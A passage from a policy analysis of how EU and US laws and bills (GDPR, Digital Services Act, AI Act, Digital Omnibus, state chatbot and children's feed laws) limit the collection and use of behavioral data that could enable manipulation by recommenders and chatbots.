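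The later version lists data minimization first among policies that could help, followed by transparency and competition. The data minimization it describes would still let companies use data for other purposes with explicit consent. That exception is a weakness, because users who don't understand what a platform can infer have little reason to refuse. A broadly stated purpose would be another weakness. A platform could declare that it collects data to recommend apps people like, and that purpose would cover the data on people's early enthusiasm that it could use to identify glossy apps.

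A strict limit on collection would avoid part of the information problem, because a regulator could enforce it without knowing which products are glossy. But to avoid blocking helpful recommendations, the regulator would still have to know in which markets gloss lasts. The model does not include estimates of ρ for real products, and according to the 2023 version, empirical research is needed to establish how common this kind of manipulation is.

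## What European law limits

European law already restricts what companies may do with behavioral data, and most of the restrictions apply to profiles. Feedback data and general models often fall outside privacy law, which stops applying once nobody can trace the information to a person. A few newer rules prohibit manipulation itself, whatever data it uses.

### What a company may collect

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to information about identifiable people. This includes conclusions about them as well as facts, such as a chatbot's saved note that a user is "anxious about debt."

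Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most here. Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Data minimization restricts the data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. A shop delivering shoes needs the customer's address but not a record of how long the customer hesitated over the price. If the shop later wants to train a sales chatbot on its order histories, it has to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one or find another legal justification, such as consent.

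Both principles limit collection, but the company chooses the purpose and can state it broadly. The EU's Court of Justice set an outer limit in October 2024, in a case the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. It ruled that data minimization forbids a platform from using all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on the data's age or type.

A company also needs one of six legal bases under Article 6. For behavioral data, the important ones are consent, a contract with the user, and the company's "legitimate interests." The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, completed its guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024*, in November 2026. Under this guidance, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must lack a less intrusive way to achieve it equally well, and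 the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

In 2023 the Court of Justice found that Meta's interest in personalized advertising did not outweigh its users' rights, so Meta needed their consent. But developers who train AI commonly rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent.

The ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, comes closer to a pure collection limit. As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, anyone who stores information on a person's device or reads information from it generally needs consent. The Court of Justice has held that this applies even if the information isn't personal, so removing names doesn't avoid the requirement. But the directive exempts whatever is necessary for a service the user has asked for, so it does little to limit the collection of what people type to a chatbot.

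### Sensitive data, objections and automated decisions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice has extended this to data that reveals them indirectly. A shop would therefore need an exception to record that a customer is depressed, even if it only guessed this from purchases. Loneliness, impulsiveness and a recent divorce are not on the list, though a manipulator might find them just as useful.

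When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation." The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling for it, is absolute. An objection takes only one person's records out of use, which achieves little where data about similar people is enough to predict that person's behavior.

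Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. In guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the rules for platforms, the EDPB (2025) did not rule out that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone could count as such a decision, particularly where the consequences are serious. Article 22 is harder to apply to persuasion. If a chatbot talks someone into a bad loan, the person makes the final decision, so the company can argue that the decision was not automated.

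### Why anonymous reactions and trained models largely escape

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that trains on people's reactions can often avoid it by deleting the identities of those who reacted. The company still needs a legal basis for handling the data until then. Replacing names with code numbers, known as pseudonymization, is not enough while the company can match the codes to people. Conversations are harder to anonymize than ratings because people mention their employers, illnesses and children.

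Trained models raise a separate issue because they might contain memorized personal data. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB when a model counts as anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens if they trained a model unlawfully. The resulting opinion (EDPB, 2024) remains the main European guidance on these points.

Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* quotes the test for anonymity, which requires that anyone using a model be unlikely to identify the people whose data trained it or to extract their data by asking it questions. Regulators apply the test case by case. A model could pass and still have learned from those people's data which appeals work best on someone who is frightened. The test doesn't protect people outside the training data on whom a company later uses the model.

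The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing and running a model. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues report in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed this but had hoped for more practical answers. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to make corrections and, in some cases, to delete the model. But if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not in itself make later use of the model unlawful. The GDPR then applies only to the personal data that the company handles when people use the model, such as their messages.

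A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion leaves out profiling, automated decisions, sensitive data and the compatibility of purposes. The GDPR's rules on these topics provide most of its protection against a company that wants to use its records to influence people.

A rule about scraping, the automated copying of web pages, could affect general models before they are trained. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, suggests that developers define precisely what they will collect, filter out certain kinds of data, skip websites that clearly object, and consider using synthetic data instead. If developers skipped patients' forums, for instance, their models might learn less about how frightened people react. But a developer could filter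 out only the names, which would do little for safety.

### Advertising and feeds on large platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, applies to online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing an interface that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to decide freely. Such designs are known as dark patterns. The article covers a misleading button even if the platform has no data about the person who clicks it. But it exempts practices that the GDPR or the EU's main consumer protection directive already covers, which removes much of its effect.

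Two other provisions limit advertising. Under Article 26, platforms may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, even if users consent. Article 28 bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Both provisions still let platforms use the same data for other purposes, such as arranging a feed, if the GDPR allows it.

Article 38 applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling (quoted in Prighter's *Recommender systems*). Amazon asked the EU's General Court to free it from this duty and lost (CJEU, *Amazon EU Sarl*, 2025).

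People get the unprofiled feed only if they choose it, and a platform can make that choice unattractive. The EDPB's 2025 guidelines therefore advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. They also advise platforms to stop collecting personal data to profile anyone who has chosen the unprofiled feed. If regulators enforce this, Article 38 will limit collection as well as use. Otherwise a platform could keep building the profile and use it if the person switches back.

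Articles 34 and 35 are broader. They require the largest services to assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. As Freshfields explains, this assessment has to include their algorithms. The duty depends on the harm, so it could cover a system that manipulates people without a profile of them. But each company makes the first assessment of its own risks and has considerable freedom in how it responds.

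Most of the DSA limits what a platform does with data it already holds. For example, it bars a video app from using a person's illness to choose their advertisements, but not from recording which videos about that illness they watched.

### Where chatbots fit

The DSA's rules for platforms apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they do not cover private conversations with a chatbot. However, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, began to consider whether to treat it as one. That status would bring the duties on systemic risk and unprofiled recommendations, but not the ban on dark patterns or the two limits on advertising, which apply only to platforms.

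The GDPR applies to chatbots of any size. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for using people's data. There may soon be specific rules for chatbot memory. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on what chatbots remember and what AI agents may do with personal data.

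### Combining data across services

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers," the few companies that run the most important platforms. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from other companies. Meta, for example, may not combine a person's Instagram and Facebook data unless that person agrees. The rule makes profiles narrower, but each service can still keep a profile based on its own data.

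Political advertising has stricter rules, which Vicinanza discusses alongside the DSA and the DMA in *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act*. Advertisers may target political ads online only with data collected from the person concerned, and only if that person has explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not use sensitive data for profiling at all. The rules cover paid messages, so they probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that slips political arguments into ordinary answers without payment.

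### Bans on manipulation itself

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and thereby seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system leads people to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, and it also applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

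Neither ban depends on where the system got its knowledge, so both can apply to a general model talking to someone it has no prior data on. They also cover systems that distort behavior unintentionally, which could include chatbots that learn to manipulate from users' ratings.

A violation of this article is hard to prove because a regulator has to connect a technique with a changed decision and then with significant harm. For example, the chatbot in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues steered people effectively, but nobody suffered significant harm from reading a sponsored book. A company that steers millions of people slightly could do more damage in total than one that seriously harms a few, and be much harder to catch.

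The AI Act forbids employers and schools to use AI that infers emotions from biometric data such as a face, a voice or a pulse, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, such systems are legal but count as high-risk. Lawmakers postponed the detailed duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026). A chatbot that judges someone's mood only from the meaning of their words is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

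Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties, which they can meet by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code names four risks that they must assess and reduce: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes personalized targeting and attempts to influence powerful decision-makers as well as large populations. This is the European rule closest to the AI safety argument, because it concerns what a model can do to anyone, including people who never gave it data. But the code is voluntary, does not forbid training on behavioral data, and largely leaves developers to define how much risk is acceptable.

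### Enforcement

The largest penalties for profiling have come under the GDPR. In October 2024 Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analyzing its members' behavior and targeting ads at them without a valid legal basis. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists a 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for making people choose between letting it combine their data and paying for a subscription. The Commission did not accept this as a free choice.

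Cases under the DSA have dealt more with design. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission raised concerns about addiction. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. TikTok can contest this view before any final decision. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a dark pattern. X let anyone buy the blue checkmark, which users took to mean that X had verified the account.

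Endless scrolling works on people the app knows nothing about, so a limit on data collection would not have prevented it. But TikTok's recommendations depend on what people watch. The Commission treated both as parts of one design, whereas a privacy regulator would examine only the recommendations.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its postponement of duties under the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR were still at the proposal stage in December 2026.

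The most disputed clause of the Digital Omnibus would write into the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Member states at first opposed this (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, April 2026). By October they had changed their minds, and the Council, which represents them, adopted a negotiating position with such a clause, Article 88bis. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A draft by two parliamentary committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

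According to KIberblick, the Council's text would work as follows:

| Subject | What the Council proposes |
|---|---|
| Developing and operating AI | Legitimate interests can suffice without consent. Companies must still weigh people's interests, and people can object. |
| Sensitive data in training | Companies may not collect it on purpose. They must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. |
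| Pseudonymized data | It would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. |
| Cookies | Consent would remain the general rule, with more exceptions, such as anonymous audience counts. |

The first change would matter most for feedback data. It would give companies a stronger legal basis for training on users' reactions, even if they kept the reactions linked to names. Because the clause also covers operating AI, companies could cite it to justify chatbot memory, and therefore user profiles. The rule on pseudonymized data could help developers of general models, who might buy pseudonymized purchase histories and treat them as outside the GDPR.

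The Council also removed a proposal that would have limited collection. The Commission wanted to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, and to require websites to respect that choice. Under the Council's text, people would still answer each website separately, though a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

### The arguments over loosening the rules

Supporters of the changes, including the Irish ministers who led the Council's negotiations, want lower costs and more innovation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Some businesses want to go further. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from simplifying the GDPR.

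A stronger argument for clearer rules is legal certainty. Developers already train on the basis of legitimate interests, but a regulator or court may weigh those interests differently after the developer has finished the model and spent the money. Developers also cannot realistically ask permission from everyone mentioned on a web page. Clearer rules could also help safety research that needs real conversations, such as Sharma and colleagues' search for disempowering answers.

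The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, calls the clause "digital expropriation." In noyb's *AI*, he argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft could use everything they have collected over decades for almost any project involving AI. He also expects the benefits to go mainly to large American companies, because most European ones have less data and capital. He seems to overstate what the clause would allow, since companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own.

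EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital-rights groups, makes the objection more carefully. It warns that a special clause for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The balancing test would remain, but its result would be partly decided in advance. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions about a draft leaked in September, adds that the Council had dropped safeguards the Commission had proposed, including an exclusion for children. The October text refers to the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would have applied anyway.

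Kitson reports that in a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting companies use personal data for AI without consent, even though the change might reduce their paperwork. Only 20% supported it.

This debate is mostly about privacy and competitiveness. The clause also matters for manipulation because it would loosen control over records of people's reactions. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such records added more to persuasion than personal information did. The practical effect is uncertain because many developers already train on these records.

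### The Digital Fairness Act

The Omnibus would loosen limits on data, but the Commission also wants stricter limits on how companies treat consumers. On November 11, 2026, it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which Parliament and the Council have yet to consider. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the proposal's main provisions.

Article 10 would forbid traders from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It resembles the DSA's ban on dark patterns but is not limited to platforms, so it should cover a shop's own chatbot. A breach would require only a likelihood of manipulation, which is easier to show than significant harm under the AI Act. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect several countries.

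Article 12 would extend the DSA's two limits on profiled advertising to other traders. Article 13 would ban personalized prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to determine this. That protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning that their customers are vulnerable. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves this out.

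The proposal also deals with addictive design, as does the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online. Before these two proposals, the term had never appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people would be able to turn addictive features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. An off switch has the same weakness as the unprofiled feed, because the people who use an app most compulsively may be the least likely to use the switch.

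It is less clear how the proposal would work for AI agents that shop on someone's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that need further study. An interface rule protects the person looking at the screen, but someone who shops through an agent may see only the result.

### How the rules apply to the four routes

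| Rule | Profile | Feedback data | General model of people | Live signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Limits collection and use | Applies until the data is anonymous | Limits collection for training; an anonymous model escapes | Applies if the person is identifiable, even without storage |
| ePrivacy Directive | Consent to read data from a device | Same, even if the data is anonymous | Little effect | Covers device data the service doesn't need |
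| DSA, Articles 26, 28 and 38 | Limits use in ads and feeds | No direct limit | No direct limit | Only where used for profiling |
| DSA, Articles 25, 34 and 35 | Covers manipulative design and systemic risks | Only through the resulting design or risk | Only through the resulting design or risk | Only through the resulting design or risk |
| DMA, Article 5(2) | Consent to combine data across services | Applies to personal data combined across services | Little effect | Little effect |
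| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans seriously harmful manipulation | Bans the resulting manipulation, not the training | Bans seriously harmful manipulation | Same; also bans most emotion recognition at work and school |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Covers personalized targeting as a risk | Covers the resulting capability | Covers the model's capability | Covers the resulting capability |
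| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Limits some ads and prices | Only through the resulting interface | Bans manipulative interfaces | Bans manipulative interfaces |

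## What US laws and bills would limit

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal laws protect particular kinds of data, such as the medical records that doctors and insurers hold and the personal data of children under 13. In 2017 Congress repealed rules that would have limited what broadband providers could do with browsing histories. By June 2026, 22 states had their own privacy laws. Most of these laws let people opt out of targeted advertising but leave companies fairly free to decide what to collect.

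The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power to make companies delete trained models as well as stored data. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, because the company had misled people about how it used those pictures. A year later it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' consent. But the FTC can act only if a company has broken a promise or a law, and one that openly trains its chatbot on users' reactions may have done neither.

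### Who decides which data is necessary

The main federal privacy bill of 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans wrote. It would require companies to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose to users, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The wording is close to the GDPR's and has the same weakness, which is that the company chooses the purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a House hearing in June that few people read the privacy policies that disclose these purposes and nobody can change them.

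The bill would let people opt out of targeted ads, of the sale of their data, and of profiling for decisions with a legal effect. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. Some Republicans doubted that this consent would mean much. Representative Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls through policies quickly and clicks "yes."

Two earlier bills would have stopped companies from choosing their own purposes for collecting data. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 would have let a company collect only the data it needed to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve another purpose listed in the bill, such as security. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared it would override their state's law. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 used a similar test and lapsed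 after the committee canceled its vote.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act imposes this stricter kind of test. It took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has requested, and it may not sell sensitive data. A chatbot company can still argue that remembering users is part of the service they requested.

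The Maryland law therefore restricts profiles, as well as feedback data that is still linked to a person. It does not cover anonymous data, so it leaves much the same gap for general models as the GDPR does. The sponsors of all these measures have argued for them mainly on privacy grounds, and the measures apply whether or not a company uses data to manipulate anyone.

### Feeds and prices built from people's behavior

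New York and California have instead restricted one use of the data, the personalized feeds that social media platforms show to minors. Under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a platform needs a parent's consent to personalize a minor's feed with information about the minor or the minor's device. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), posts from accounts the child follows and answers to a search can fall outside the law's definition of a personalized feed. New York passed the law in 2024, but its rules take effect on January 25, 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued on November 23, 2026, to block them.

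California's SB 976 similarly targets feeds built from a user's past behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The law turns off this personalization for minors by default, and platforms need a parent's consent to turn it on. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Until 2027, the feed restriction applies to users a platform knows to be minors; after that, platforms must assess users' ages. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions, and Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports a further refusal. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, California went further with AB 1709, which bars platforms from giving under-16s personalized feeds, autoplay and other features the law classes as addictive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026,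 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

These laws limit only how a platform uses a profile in one part of its service. They don't by themselves stop the platform from recording what a 15-year-old watches. They also seem to permit a feed that shows every teenager whatever has kept most other teenagers watching, because that requires no information about the individual viewer. Feedback data and general models could therefore still shape the feed. The sponsors' stated concern is addiction. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, spoke of "reclaiming childhood."

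New York passed a companion law that does limit collection. Since June 2025, the Child Data Protection Act has required online services to get informed consent before processing the data of users aged 13 to 17, unless the processing is strictly necessary for certain purposes. A federal bill, the GUARDIAN Act, would require social media platforms to get parental consent before processing the data of anyone under 16. Parents could withdraw consent and have the account and data deleted. A House subcommittee approved the bill on September 1, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

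Such rules also depend on what a company must know about a user's age. For services that aren't aimed at children, federal law now applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child, which rewards companies for not finding out. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) compares two proposed replacements. The Senate's COPPA 2.0 would add knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances. A House bill would cover large platforms that willfully disregarded signs of a user's age, but keep the actual-knowledge standard for smaller companies.

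Maryland and Connecticut have also enacted laws (HB 895 and SB 5) that forbid retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set a customized price for a consumer, according to slides by the law firm FKKS. These laws address something close to the harm in Dai and Koh's model, but they would not stop a seller from using the same data to choose which arguments to make to that consumer.

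### What chatbot companies may keep, sell and learn from

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. By late August, the tracker listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, a few of them from 2025. The earliest laws mostly required chatbots to disclose that they were not human and to direct suicidal users to help. Bills in 2026 expanded to other matters, including techniques that keep people talking, according to the Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*.

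The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists data provisions ranging from minimization and encryption requirements to bans on selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. Fewer bills would restrict training, and those mostly concern minors' data.

Utah's HB 452, in force since 2025, has one of the more precise rules. It bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling what users type or using it to select and tailor advertisements. If someone tells such a chatbot that they can't sleep, the company may not use that message to choose an ad for sleeping pills. Few American rules cover what a user says in the current conversation as well as stored profiles. But this one applies only to mental health chatbots, and people also tell general-purpose chatbots that they can't sleep.

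New Jersey's A5607 would do more about feedback data. EPIC, which helped write the model bill behind A5607, reports that the bill would limit the use of personal data for training, ad targeting and extensive harmful profiling. The bill would also make it easier for people harmed by chatbots to sue. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19, 2026, and it can carry over into 2027. EPIC's witness defended the data limits on privacy grounds, as a way to stop companies from exploiting personal data. If the training limit covers only personal data, companies could still train on anonymous ratings.

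Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, would also limit training and the collection or sharing of data, and restrict efforts to keep users engaged. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

New York's S9051B, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, mainly restricts how chatbots behave. From January 1, 2027, companion chatbots may not use any of 12 kinds of "unsafe" features with minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said chatbots would also no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. That restriction limits profiles of minors, while the bans on behavior apply even if the chatbot knows nothing about the child. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and courts can order companies to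 delete data they obtained unlawfully.

Supporters of this law came closer to an argument about manipulation. Alex Bores, who carried the bill in the Assembly, said it would protect children from "predatory AI algorithms." California's SB 1119, signed in September, bars emotionally manipulative behavior by companion chatbots and requires outside audits, though it too concerns children. Gluck told LaCasse that New York's categories are so broad that it is unclear what separates ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. For example, a chatbot's question about an exam the child mentioned earlier could be normal courtesy or a way of building an attachment.

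One proposal in Congress would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). A sales ban would keep one company's profile of a user from reaching other companies, but by itself would not stop the first company from using it. Other bills have advanced further. In June 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package that covers chatbots. In August, a Senate committee approved four separate bills, including the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless."

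States can also act under older laws that don't mention data. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Such a case depends on what the chatbot did to people, regardless of how it was able to do it.

### Data brokers and foreign governments

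Data brokers sell information about people they usually have no direct dealings with, which lets a company build a profile of someone who has never used its service. Californians can send a single request asking all registered brokers to delete their data. The National Law Review reports that Hochul has promised similar legislation in New York. The KIDS Act would create a national registry of brokers. Deletion makes profiles harder to buy but doesn't change models that have already been trained.

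The rules on foreign access to data differ in purpose from the others and come closest to a safety argument. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data includes private messages, video choices and records of a person's activity across websites. The Act applies only to brokers and only to data that can be linked to someone, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from collecting the worries an American types into its chatbot.

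A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that would give six countries, including China and Russia, access to certain data above set quantities, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even when the data is anonymous or encrypted. It carries out a 2024 order by President Biden, which warned that hostile countries could use AI to analyze such data for espionage and influence operations, and could also use it to improve their AI.

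By that reasoning, records without names are dangerous because of what someone could learn from them, which is also the argument for limiting feedback data and general models. The rule is narrower than this reasoning, since it covers purchase histories but not clicks, viewing times or ratings as such, and it doesn't limit what American companies themselves do with any of this data.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Routes it mainly touches | Sponsors' main reason |
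|---|---|---|---|
| SECURE Data Act (federal) | Bill; House hearing in June | Profile | Privacy, certainty for businesses |
| Maryland privacy law | In force | Profile; feedback data linked to a person | Privacy |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Rules start January 25, 2027; lawsuit pending | Profile, in minors' feeds | Addiction |
| California SB 976 | Judge refused to block it; appeal pending | Profile, in minors' feeds | Addiction |
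| Utah HB 452 | In force | Profile and live signals, in ads | Privacy, consumer protection |
| New Jersey A5607 | Bill; passed one committee | Profile, feedback data | Privacy, liability for harm |
| New York S9051B | Starts January 1, 2027 | Profile; bans some behavior by any route | Harm to children |
| Foreign-adversary data rules | In force | Profile, general model | Security, including foreign influence |

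### Whether limits on data restrict speech

Companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment, an option they lack in Europe. Platforms argue that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court agreed that content moderation can be protected expression, but the majority did not decide whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave.

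Judge Davila relied on that difference in the California case. In his view, a platform expresses a value when it bans posts about self-harm, but expresses nothing when it shows someone cat videos because an algorithm predicts they will watch, and the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's apparent interests. The comparison slightly understates the feed's influence, since training a feed to hold attention over months may reward it for changing those interests. But changing people's tastes without anyone at the company intending it doesn't make the feed more clearly a message.

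Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, raises a different objection on behalf of EFF. He argues that teenagers have a right to receive speech and that recommendations help them find it. EFF objects to this law because it interferes with young people's access to other users' posts. It does not oppose every limit on the use of behavioral data, and it supports a ban on behavioral advertising.

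In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted data to weaken persuasion. Drug companies were buying pharmacy records that showed what each doctor prescribed, and their sales staff used the records to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Court ruled against the law because it singled out marketing while letting others use the same records. It suggested that a broader privacy rule with few exceptions would have been easier to defend.

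In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The government had argued that China could collect Americans' data and covertly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the first reason, which did not depend on the content of anyone's speech. These two cases suggest that a general limit on collection has a better chance in court than a rule aimed at persuasion, even if lawmakers care more about the persuasion.

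This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots because they write their own sentences instead of ranking other people's posts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech, but that was an early ruling in a single case. A rule about what data a company may store or train on would partly avoid the question of whether the output is protected, since it wouldn't directly regulate what the chatbot says.

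### Age checks that need more data

Laws that protect only minors require companies to find out who is a minor, so they affect adults too. NetChoice complains that New York's rules burden adults who want to keep their personalized feeds. *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote* (McKinney, 2026) calls the four Senate bills censorious and "privacy invasive." House Democrats raised the same worry about the GUARDIAN Act, saying it might lead to widespread checks using government IDs or face scans. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously, would bring age verification to chatbots (Orrick's *AI Law Center*, 2026).

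Lawmakers have tried to limit the harm from collecting data to check users' ages. New York's feed rules require companies to offer a way to prove age without a government ID and restrict how they use the information. Under S9051B, chatbot companies must delete age data after checking a user's age. The GUARDIAN Act's sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, pointed to its security requirements for such data.

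These safeguards help with the data an age check collects, but some checks also rely on data that other companies already hold. An executive at Verifymy, an age-check company, told Vielkind that it can estimate age from an email address alone by looking at where the address has been used before, such as with mortgage lenders, credit card companies or utilities.

The GUARDIAN Act would also let a parent who closes a child's account first download a full record of the child's data. Representative Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that this could reveal children's private conversations to parents in unsafe homes. A limit that applied to users of every age would require no age checks or parental involvement, but companies and adults who like their feeds would resist it much more.

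### Federal preemption and the midterms

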